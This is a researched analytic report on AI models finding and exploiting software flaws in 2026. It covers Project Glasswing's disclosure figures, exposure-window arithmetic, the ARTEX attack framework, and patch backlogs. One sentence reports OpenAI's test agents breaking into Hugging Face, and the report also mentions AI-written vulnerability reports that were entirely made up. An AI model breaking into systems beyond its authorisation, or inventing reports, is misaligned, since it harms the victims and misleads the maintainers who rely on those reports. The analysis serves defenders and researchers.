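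David and Gervais propose including code with no known flaws, to measure false alarms. The test would also need flaws that none of the models could have read about in training, which now rules out Anthropic's published examples. Fuzzers and static analysers should get the same budget as the models, and some of the flaws should be ones that don't cause a crash. Running each model in two or three different scaffolds would show how much of the result is due to the system around the model.

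Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's test on OSS-Fuzz projects may be the closest to such a comparison, although it also measures skill at building exploits. In April, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had the same number of runs, but Fort estimates that Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token. If both models used similar numbers of tokens, Opus 4.6 could have had five runs at each entry point for the price of Mythos Preview's one. If the extra runs had caused new crashes instead of repeating old ones, Opus 4.6 might have closed much of the gap in minor crashes.

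## Can gradual improvement still cause a sudden change in risk?

Gradual improvement can cause a sudden change in risk when safety depends on acting before attackers do. If attackers become slightly faster, an organisation that used to install patches just in time may now install them a day late and be exposed. AI models can now build some exploits faster than most organisations install patches. It is less certain that slow exploit-writing had been protecting those organisations.

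### The incremental-step argument

In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan call Mythos Preview incremental, but they warn that people tend to overlook large changes made of small steps. They call this "shifting baseline syndrome" and say it has already affected online privacy. Someone who compares each new model only with the previous one will see a modest improvement every time, and may never notice that machines that once couldn't find serious flaws now find them routinely.

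Schneier and Raghavan concede a lot here to people who call the model a step change. They accept that it found flaws thousands of developers had missed, and they consider it unimportant whether the ability arrived last year or will arrive next year. The size of each step matters much less to a hospital deciding how quickly to patch than to someone forecasting the next model.

They expect defenders to benefit most "eventually, probably", and do not accept that attackers will gain a permanent advantage. They expect the benefits to start with phones, browsers and major internet services, which their makers can update quickly. Cars, electrical transformers and older banking and airline systems will take longer. Carlini and colleagues call the same model a watershed but make a similar forecast.

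### Known flaws, known techniques and old defences

In *Mythos*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, O'Connor and Roccia argue for continuity more bluntly, telling readers that "you could already do this". Neither had used Mythos Preview. They point to earlier AI systems that found serious flaws using weaker models and good scaffolds.

AI tools find familiar kinds of flaw and exploit them with familiar techniques, but an attack doesn't have to be new to do great damage if enough machines lack the patch. In 2017 the self-spreading program WannaCry used a flaw that Microsoft had patched 59 days earlier. It disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts, according to *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026).

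A better argument is that old defences still work. Schneier and Raghavan recommend putting equipment that nobody can patch behind a strict firewall, and giving each part of a system only the access it needs. O'Connor and Roccia add that standard defences greatly reduced the models' success on ExploitGym, the test of 898 patched vulnerabilities. These defences can help even if an attack comes before a patch is installed, so faster exploit-writing does most harm to organisations that rely on patching alone.

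O'Connor and Roccia say the change with Mythos Preview is that the work now takes little engineering. They offer this as a reason not to panic, but it is also the main premise of the opposing argument, which is that attacks can suddenly become practical once the time, skill or money they need falls below a certain level.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between the existence of a working exploit and the installation of the fix. If attackers start work when the software's maker publishes a patch, its length is:

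days to install the patch − days to build the exploit

If the result is negative, the organisation has patched in time and the window is zero.

In a hypothetical example, one organisation installs every patch after 10 days and another after 30. A skilled person needs 14 days to work out an exploit from the published fix, and AI gradually reduces this to one day.

| Days to build the exploit | Exposure if patching takes 10 days | Exposure if patching takes 30 days |
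|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 16 |
| 12 | 0 | 18 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 7 | 3 | 23 |
| 4 | 6 | 26 |
| 1 | 9 | 29 |

The improvement from 14 days to 10 makes no difference to the faster organisation. Any further improvement exposes it to attacks it used to avoid completely, and it ends up with nine days of exposure although its own habits have not changed. The slower organisation was exposed all along, and its window of exposure grows from 16 days to 29.

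Organisations that patch slowly leave flaws open the longest, and Paysafe's Alan Osborne says in TechTarget that the risk is most credible for them. But the abrupt change in risk happens to organisations that used to patch just fast enough to stay ahead of attackers.

Most organisations are probably not in that group. According to the security company Zafran's summary of Verizon data from more than 13,000 organisations, the median time to completely fix flaws that attackers were known to be using was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 days a year earlier. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days, which the credit-rating company Moody's calculated using data from February 2026. With a 43-day delay, the window in the example grows from 29 days to 42, which is worse but not a sudden loss of safety.

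The effect on a whole economy also depends on how patching times are spread. If they are spread evenly, the number of exposed organisations rises smoothly as attacks get faster. It rises suddenly only if many organisations patch at about the same time, which is common because they follow the same deadlines and use the same update services. Microsoft's Windows Autopatch service, for example, takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's devices and forces a restart on day 11. If the time needed to build an exploit fell from 12 days to six, many Windows machines would therefore become exposed at once.

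The example matters less for equipment that nobody patches, because attackers have no deadline for exploiting it. Cheaper exploits can still put such equipment at risk by making it worth attacking for the first time.

### From patch to exploit in a day

Carlini and colleagues tested how quickly a model can turn a published flaw into an exploit. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws and asked it to choose the promising ones. It chose 40 and built working exploits for more than half. Of the two exploits they describe, one took half a day and cost under $1,000, and the other, which combined two flaws, took under a day and cost under $2,000. They say this kind of work used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw.

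The researchers thought those two examples showed the model at its best. The flaws had also been public for more than a year, so the model's training data might have included descriptions of them. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the model built equally sophisticated exploits for unpublished flaws.

A later Anthropic test, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), largely avoids the problem. It used 21 Windows flaws that became public after the models' training data ended. The models had the program before and after the patch, but not its source code. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

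The same researchers tried Mythos Preview on 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. It built its first exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. The exploits worked against the engine on its own, so an attack on the complete browser would need more work.

For that first exploit, the corrected source code had been public for 18 days before Mozilla released the updated browser. An attacker could have had an exploit more than two weeks before even the fastest users could install the fix. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it involved, before any patch was public. In such cases an attacker can start from a rumour, so the window is longer than the formula gives.

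Xiao and colleagues' results are impressive but do not quite support their conclusion that one person with no specialist knowledge can turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon. The model failed to build a full exploit for 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, and the Firefox exploits took longer than an afternoon. Xiao and colleagues also concede that earlier models could probably have built such exploits with enough time and a good scaffold, and that the change is in speed and volume.

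### Less skill, fewer experts, more targets

The Windows test shows how gradual improvement can lead to a sudden jump in capability. The models differed only moderately at triggering a flaw to crash the machine, which is an early stage of building an exploit.

| Model | Windows flaws triggered (of 21) | Full exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 13 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
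| Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |

Opus 4.8 several times produced most of the pieces of an exploit but could not put them together, so an attacker using it would still have needed an expert to finish the exploit. With Mythos Preview, no expert was necessary for those eight flaws.

There is less evidence that unskilled people can carry out whole attacks. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. But these were professional engineers at the company that built the model. Criminals have had mixed results. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the first confirmed zero-day exploit they built with AI probably failed because of their own errors.

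Building an exploit is also only part of an attack. Xiao and colleagues note that the attacker must still find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. For July to September 2026, the security company Rapid7 found that in the cases it had documented, people still chose the targets and objectives, and AI helped with tactics and execution (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

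An exploit works on every machine with the same flaw, so attackers could already hit many targets without AI. Ezra and Zhang, writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argue that AI reduces the human effort needed for the rest of the attack, such as exploring a victim's network and adapting the exploit to an unusual setup. In their view, small organisations often escaped attacks of this kind because attacking them was not worth a skilled person's time.

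This creates a second threshold, based on money. Suppose, again as an illustration, that breaking into a small firm earns a criminal $5,000 and that a skilled attacker's time costs $1,000 a day. A ten-day attack loses $5,000 and a six-day attack loses $1,000. A four-day attack makes a profit, and so do attacks on all similar firms. Moody's analysts expect smaller companies to become worthwhile targets as costs fall. They say high computing costs and restricted access to the best models currently limit large campaigns, though one operator used a cheap open-weight model to break into hundreds of organisations in early September.

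### How soon do attacks begin?

If faster exploit-writing matters in practice, attacks should follow disclosure more quickly. Security companies measure this delay differently, and their figures look contradictory at first.

| Data from | Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | mean time from disclosure to attack | 63 days (2018–19), 32 days (2021–22), 5 days (2023) | −7 days (2025) |
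| VulnCheck | median time from CVE publication to first known attack | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| VulnCheck | share of attacked flaws with an attack by publication day | 23.6% (2024), 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | average time from disclosure to attack, serious flaws only | – | 3 days (July–September 2026) |

The negative figure from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, means attacks came before the fix on average. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the latest value, and Ezra and Zhang give the earlier ones. The average includes zero-days, so a few flaws that attackers used long before disclosure can pull it below zero even if most attacks come later.

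Most attacks do come later in VulnCheck's data. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in the first half of 2026. More than three-quarters had no known attack by the day their CVE was published. The sample covers flaws of all ages and severities, and a third were in systems for managing websites. Rapid7's much shorter average comes from only 43 serious flaws, 34 of which an attacker could exploit without a password or any action by the victim. Rapid7 found that 71% of the attacks it tracked began within a week of disclosure.

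Attacks are coming sooner, but the data do not show that AI is the main cause. Mandiant's average had already fallen from 63 days to five by 2023, before AI agents could build serious exploits. VulnCheck's median fell by a third in 2026, but the number of flaws attacked within 31 days of publication was about 200, close to the figures for 2024 and 2025. A rush to exploit newly patched flaws should have raised that number.

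Google's threat researchers offer some support for the other side. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that they attribute most of the growth in exploited flaws in 2026 to N-days. They also say attackers may be using AI to analyse patches, though they don't claim to have observed this.

### What if writing exploits was never the obstacle?

The exposure example assumes that attackers were waiting for an exploit. If they already had one before the patch came out, building it faster would not change the exposure. If attacks start seven days before the patch, the organisation that takes 10 days to install it is exposed for 17 days, with or without AI. Ezra and Zhang accept that professional groups, mostly government hackers and ransomware gangs, were already attacking internet-facing equipment before patches came out. They argue that AI lets less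 capable attackers do the same.

Attackers also may not need more exploits. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that 31% of data breaches began with an exploited flaw. This was the most common way in, but the other 69% began differently, for example with a stolen password.

Some of Ezra and Zhang's colleagues come close to saying that writing exploits was never the obstacle. They point out that Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits released in 2003, did not bring disaster, although people feared it would turn every amateur into a dangerous hacker. Ezra and Zhang reply that Metasploit made exploits easy to use, but an expert still had to write each one and a person still had to run the attack. They consider WannaCry a better precedent because it followed the leak of a powerful US National Security Agency exploit.

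Osborne takes the milder view that AI will be "an accelerant" rather than the trigger of a crisis, since most organisations already know of more flaws than they can fix. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek says company boards often mistake the real explosion in flaws found by AI for an explosion in exploitation, which "hasn't materialized". Garrity calls AI's abilities overhyped relative to the evidence so far, but does not consider the risk imaginary. Beek's and Garrity's data are what one would expect if something other than the difficulty of getting exploits were holding attackers back, though neither of them says exploits were always easy to get.

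Google's researchers saw attacks on only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, and both sides can explain why the figure is so low. Attackers may have had all the exploits they needed. Timothée Chauvin of Epoch AI, whom Ezra and Zhang quote, thinks they mostly lacked the time to exploit more. If he is right, the number of flaws attacked soon after disclosure should rise as capable models reach more people.

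VulnCheck's flat figure is weak evidence against him, because its data end in June, when few attackers could have had a model as good as Mythos Preview. According to Poireault, the AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best models in cyber skill. On that estimate, a model that capable would have become available for attackers to download between August and November 2026.

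## Has cheaper bug-finding led to more successful attacks?

Public records up to the summer of 2026 show no rise in successful attacks that anyone can trace to cheaper bug-finding. Companies with access to Mythos Preview disclosed more than twice as many vulnerabilities as before, but attackers did not noticeably exploit the extra ones. AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in the autumn, but in cases where officials have described the methods, attackers mostly automated familiar attacks on familiar weaknesses.

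### How Mosk compared the firms

The most detailed evidence comes from a November 2026 study by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London. He collected 177,104 vulnerabilities disclosed between January 2024 and October 2026, nearly all of them from the CVE list. He linked each one to the firms whose products it affected, to two catalogues of flaws that attackers have used and, where he could, to the people who found it.

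Counting disclosures before and after the launch would not be enough, because they might have risen anyway. Mosk therefore compared 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, such as Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda, which Anthropic's terms barred from the model throughout. The 13 were the launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. If both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, any extra growth among the Glasswing firms is the effect of access. For each firm and month from October 2025 to September 2026, he fitted this equation:

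log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access

Here *N* is the number of vulnerabilities the firm disclosed, and "access" is 1 once the firm has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect allows for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft disclosing far more than Tenda. The month effect allows for changes that affect every firm. Mosk estimated *β* at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures by firms with access rose by about 120% relative to those by the Chinese firms.

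The raw increase was larger, with the average Glasswing firm going from 29 disclosures a month to 116. Microsoft and Google account for much of that, but the equation gives every firm equal weight. When Mosk used a method that gives more weight to large firms, the increase was about 210%.

### More flaws, and more serious ones

Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which can do more damage than the median flaw on the CVE list, also rose, by about 150%. Disclosures of memory errors roughly doubled, and so did disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. That second increase is useful evidence that AI-assisted searches find more than memory errors, which made up most of Anthropic's published examples. However, Mosk classified the flaws by type and did not know which tool found each one.

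Software makers fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk measured this with records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors still took a median of one day to pass on a fix. These figures cover only flaws already fixed and disclosed, so they would not show a growing backlog of unfixed ones.

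The firms' own security teams had the largest increase in vulnerabilities found, from about 4 a month to 32. But outsiders, who had no access to Mythos Preview, still found more in total.

| Who found the flaw | Per Glasswing firm and month, before access | After access |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own team | 4 | 32 |
| Outside researchers and organisations | 18 | 54 |
| Unknown | 7 | 30 |

The firms' own teams therefore account for only about a third of the increase, or two fifths counting flaws that a firm listed without crediting anyone. Most of the growth in outside reports came from people with no recorded finds in 2024. They may have used publicly available AI models, though Mosk's data cannot confirm it.

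Established outside researchers behaved differently. Many earn bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws, and now had to compete with the firms' own AI-assisted searches. Mosk followed 7,237 of them and estimated that, after the launch, someone who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Researchers were no less active overall, so some of the model's benefit may have reached software that nobody had used it on.

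These percentages describe small numbers. Among the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing firms' code, the fall was about one flaw every two years in that code. Their reports had also been falling gradually during 2025, so the launch may not have caused all of the decline.

### Was it access to the model?

Anthropic chose the Glasswing firms, and they differ from Chinese router makers in many ways. They might have adopted other AI tools sooner, for example. Mosk ran several checks for this:

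- He pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, and found no effect.
- He allowed the Glasswing firms to have their own long-term trend, and disclosures still doubled.
- He left out one Glasswing firm at a time, and the increase stayed between about 100% and 140%.
- He looked for signs that China had begun to hide flaws after April, which would have exaggerated the difference. Chinese firms actually published more of their own vulnerabilities than before.

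Two other checks produced smaller effects. In one, a comparison with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, the increase was about 40% and only weakly significant. Mosk ended that comparison in May because some of these firms may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the programme in June. The short period explains much of why the effect was smaller, since the gap with the Chinese firms was also modest in April and May and widened later.

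The other check concerned Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February and which Chinese firms also could not use. When Mosk separated the effects of the two models, the increase from April fell to about 63%, on top of a rise of about 57% that began in February. Some of the February increase may be due to Mythos Preview, because launch partners were already using it in March. Even so, 120% probably overstates what Mythos Preview added.

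Like Epoch AI's vulnerability counts, the study cannot separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more searching, because Anthropic gave the firms large usage credits along with access. Chinese firms also had capable domestic models, so Mosk measured the advantage of Mythos Preview over weaker AI rather than over no AI.

### Did attackers exploit the extra flaws?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. Mosk found that this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The share would have fallen even if attackers had changed nothing, so the drop alone is not enough to conclude that defenders gained ground.

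The Glasswing firms together had been disclosing about 340 vulnerabilities a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of these, or 1.9%, within three months. If the firms disclose 680 a month and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to just under 1%, but customers are no safer from those flaws.

The effect is even stronger for zero-days. Software makers often learn of these because somebody notices an attack, whereas attackers are usually not using the flaws found by searching code. Finding many more flaws by searching will therefore reduce the zero-day share almost automatically. Mosk attributes the fall in the share to this dilution and calls the fall "suggestive rather than established".

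The number of exploited vulnerabilities is a better test, and Mosk found no significant change in it. If defenders were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. It had not fallen, but Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, and most of those that attackers had used by September were probably developed before the launch.

The finding of "no significant change" is weaker than it sounds. Mosk used the 26 large firms outside China for these counts, so they cover only two months of disclosures after the launch, April and May. He could not use the Chinese firms because evidence of attacks on their products appears too slowly, a median of 175 days after disclosure. In the main study period, attackers exploited eight vulnerabilities in Chinese firms' products within three months of disclosure, compared with 59 in the Glasswing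 firms' products.

Mosk says the counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. For vulnerabilities exploited within three months, his figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 68% to a rise of about 38%. For those exploited within one month, the interval runs from a fall of about 54% to a rise of about 164%, so the one-month counts don't rule out a doubling.

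His figures on published exploits are better evidence of what limits attackers. Security researchers often post code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. The number of Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities with such code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but attacks did not visibly increase. This fits both Timothée Chauvin's view that attackers lacked time and the view that they already had enough exploits.

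Mosk could not observe whether customers installed the fixes, so the extra disclosures could have left customers who patch slowly with more N-days, even though attackers had not yet used them. His results also cover only the period in which defenders had a head start.

### The autumn rise in attacks

On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. By then, software makers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand in a month. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

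Three weeks later the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post about AI-assisted attacks. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in them since September, according to Martin (2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks. This software lets AI agents carry out an attack, and was originally meant for authorised security testing. Attackers ran it on cheap open-weight models, or on commercial models through illegal resellers.

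The agency wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker could not already get. The attacks had changed in speed, cost and persistence. For instance, an agent can find in minutes a forgotten access key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future tools might be stealthier. The agency thought standard precautions would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

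This helps reconcile the agency's two statements. Attackers who use forgotten keys do not need newly discovered software flaws, so AI-assisted attacks can increase while most of those flaws go unused.

Japan has the most dramatic figures. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The monthly total had been below 200 from April to June. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September, so the rate rose from about 10 reports a day that month to about 52 in early October.

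But these are reports from affected companies, not a count of attacks. When someone breaks into a cloud provider, each of its customers may have to file a report. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an attack on 13 November on a data service called KARTE that affected about 2,200 companies. If they all filed reports, that one attack would produce more reports than the 2,094 the regulator had received from April to mid-October. Companies also report a breach when they discover it, which may be long after it happened.

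There probably was a real increase in attacks as well. A research company's survey, also described by Jiji Press, counted breaches at cloud service providers separately and found fewer than 10 a month until the summer and 52 in November. Nippon.com says many of the breaches "are thought" to involve AI, but it gives no evidence for individual cases and doesn't say which flaws attackers used.

The FBI warned on 5 December of AI-assisted campaigns against government, police and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) also reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI did not name victims or say how many there were.

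Its main example was ARTEX, a free tool for authorised attack testing that came out in July. Attackers were misusing it by August, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), which summarises a report by The Hacker News. ARTEX was gone from the code-sharing site GitHub after 8 October, but copies had already spread. Researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to legitimate testers. People still chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

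The FBI describes attacks that chain several small misconfigurations to gain administrator control (Constantin, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, 2026). A misconfiguration, such as leaving a private system open to the internet, is usually the owner's mistake, not a flaw in the software. Finding more bugs in source code does not create such mistakes, and installing patches does not correct them.

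### How firmly is AI's role established?

Investigators can sometimes recognise an AI tool by the traces it leaves. ARTEX may put its own name in file names or in the label a program sends when it contacts a website. According to Constantin, AI agents also correct failed requests faster than people do, and attackers using them may create several accounts within seconds. But an attacker can change the label to something harmless, and ordinary automated programs are fast too.

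The security company Darktrace, which sells AI-based defences, described attacks with possible signs of AI use, including their speed. Attackers exploited React2Shell, a flaw in software for building websites, within days of its disclosure, and broke into one vulnerable cloud machine less than two minutes after it went online. Speed alone doesn't show that AI was involved, because ordinary scanning programs can also find new machines quickly. Darktrace's better evidence is a piece of malicious software from these attacks that it believes a language model wrote. Even if Darktrace is right, that wouldn't show that AI found the flaw or built the exploit.

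| Case | What attackers exploited | Evidence of AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| UK attacks since September | Known kinds of weakness | The NCSC identified the tools that attackers used |
| FBI warning | Chains of misconfigurations | Traces of ARTEX and similar tools; no named victims |
| European Commission, October | Not stated | Martin says attackers reportedly used ARTEX |
| Japanese breaches | Mostly not stated | Suspicion only |
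| React2Shell | A published flaw | One sample of malicious software that Darktrace attributes to AI |
| Criminals' zero-day exploit | A previously unknown flaw | Google confirmed AI's role, but the exploit probably failed |

The FBI has said that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX, according to Martin. Suspicion of state involvement is weaker in Japan. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* (2026) reports concern that attackers used Chinese-developed AI in a wave of breaches, one of which may have exposed the details of tens of thousands of police employees. The use of Chinese AI would not show that China was responsible, because anyone can download many Chinese models.

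In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, without any criminal's help.

Of the cases in the table, only the criminals' zero-day exploit clearly involved a newly found flaw. Other attacks may have used one too, since victims often never learn how an attacker got in, and a successful zero-day attack can stay hidden for months. But the known cases are much better evidence that AI makes attacks easier to carry out than that attackers are using it to find new flaws.

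### What each reading of "step change" predicted

If language models search for flaws in a new way, defenders who use them should find flaws that older tools tend to miss. Mosk's results fit this prediction, because discoveries of flaws that require understanding the program's purpose rose about as much as discoveries of flaws that an automatic test can confirm. There is little sign so far that attackers are making similar discoveries.

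People who believed Mythos Preview had broken from the capability trend could expect a delay before any harm, because Anthropic was keeping the model from most attackers. The quiet spring and summer fit that view. The timing of the autumn rise seems to fit too, since the AI Security Institute's estimates imply that open-weight models reached a similar level between August and November.

But the details fit less well, because a model that can build exploits for difficult targets should lead to attacks on difficult targets, and the UK agency saw old weaknesses and tools with no new abilities. A simpler explanation is the release of ARTEX in July, which gave attackers a ready-made scaffold. The models that could run it may have been good enough for months. The two explanations could both be true, and nobody has published data that would distinguish between them, such as a record of which model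 each attacker used.

Ollie Whitehouse, the UK agency's chief technology officer, had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovered old flaws, according to The Record. The wave of updates came, but by early November the figures showed no sign of the sharp rise in exploits for newly found flaws that many people had feared.

Attacks did become more common, but the main reason seems to be that AI does work that used to take a person's time. This is closer to Ezra and Zhang's prediction that AI would make smaller targets worth attacking. In early September, for example, one operator used a cheap open-weight model to break into hundreds of organisations.

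Schneier and Raghavan's forecast of frequent attacks without a break in the trend has also held up well. Alan Osborne's description of AI as "an accelerant" matches the UK agency's account almost exactly. But the sharp rise in the autumn counts against the view that gradual technical progress would bring only a gradual increase in attacks.

Mosk can test whether the calm in his data lasted by applying the same method to later months. Vulnerabilities disclosed in October 2026, when capable open-weight models and ARTEX were in circulation, will have been public for a full 90 days by the end of January 2027.

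## Can software makers fix flaws as fast as AI finds them?

Microsoft now fixes about ten times as many flaws a month as it used to, but many open-source projects cannot keep up. By November 2026 their maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after a project's code, had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Checking whether a report describes a real security problem, or getting users to install the fix, often takes longer than writing the fix.

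### From suspected flaw to installed fix

Suppose a model suspects that the picture app does not check a picture's size. Five things have to happen before the app's users are safe, and most of them take somebody's time:

1. Someone reproduces the flaw and judges how much damage an attacker could do with it. Anthropic uses six outside security firms for this.
2. They write a report and send it privately to the maintainer. Anthropic says it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.
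3. The maintainer checks the report again, decides how severe the flaw is, and writes a patch.
4. The maintainer releases the patch. A minor fix usually waits for the next regular release. For example, daniel.haxx.se put off publishing the one vulnerability confirmed from May's Mythos Preview scan until curl's late-June release.
5. Users install the update, and companies often test it first.

By convention, researchers publish a flaw's details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic follows this convention, which gives users time to update but also means that public records lag months behind what the models have found.

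### Project Glasswing's totals

At the time of the April announcement, software makers had patched under 1% of Mythos Preview's findings. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Within a month, most partners had each found hundreds in their own software. Anthropic did not say how many of these the partners had fixed. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software without announcing who found the flaw.

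Anthropic (2026) publishes the open-source totals on a dashboard. The table compares them with the May figures, some of which come from Coopersmith's (2026) message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
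| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

*The May figures for review and confirmation cover only flaws that the model rated high or critical. Many reports went to maintainers without review.*

Between those dates, the models produced about 90 new candidate flaws a day, Anthropic reported about 21 a day, and maintainers patched about three. The share of reported flaws that had been patched rose from 6% to 12%, so repairs are speeding up, but the number still unpatched grew from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

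Most candidates, meaning distinct crashes or suspected flaws that a model produced, have never reached a maintainer, so it would be unfair to blame maintainers for the fact that fewer than 2% have a patch. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". Reporting is also slow. By November, only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings had gone to maintainers through the review process, although some of the rest were duplicates of known flaws.

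Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws by May. Anthropic had already said, in the update he was criticising, that the 90 days had barely begun, that it had probably missed some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. The first explanation is weaker now. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, nearly 1,000 of those reports would still lack a patch more than five months later, minus any that Anthropic has since withdrawn or found to be duplicates.

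Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch, so it leaves out the slowest repairs.

### VulnCheck's lower count

Patrick Garrity gives a much harsher account in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counts only 217 fixes, with 15 new ones between early September and early November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest too.

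Cornelißen traced the difference between two counts of fixed flaws. Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 findings as "fixed", but the company counts 629 for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of how many flaws now have a fix.

Garrity also noticed that findings marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670 in those two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own. The increase therefore doesn't support his inference that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Many of these duplicates had already gone to maintainers, who therefore had to deal with some flaws more than once.

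### Were only 17% of the findings real?

Adam Shostack, a specialist in how attackers might threaten a system, calculated a much lower success rate than Anthropic's. In *Vulnerability Finding*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he divided 3,900 vulnerabilities by 23,019 candidates and concluded that about 17% were true positives. At that rate, a team using Mythos Preview would have to examine six reports for each flaw worth fixing.

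The two numbers do not count the same thing. The 23,019 candidates included flaws of every severity. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical, and reviewers had confirmed that severity for 62.4% of those they examined. Anthropic multiplied the two:

6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,900

The result is therefore a forecast of how many serious flaws the scan would yield. Shostack's calculation counts a real flaw of medium severity as a failure. In May, 90.6% of the serious-rated candidates that people had reviewed were true positives.

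Anthropic's figure had risen to 94.2% by November, but reviewers had examined only 17% of the candidates. They started with those the model rated most serious, so the rest may contain more mistakes. The figure also includes real bugs that maintainers already knew about or do not intend to fix.

Shostack is right that the model creates a lot of work for people. In April, Anthropic's contractors mostly agreed with the model's severity ratings, but in the larger group reviewed by May, more than a third of the findings rated serious were less serious or not real. A maintainer who trusted the ratings would often fix the wrong flaws first.

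### From bad reports to too many good ones

Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that the curl project's seven-person security team was getting three or four reports a week, most of which did not describe real security problems. Some AI-written ones were entirely invented. His slides for a talk in October 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, include a report in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugger output were all made up.

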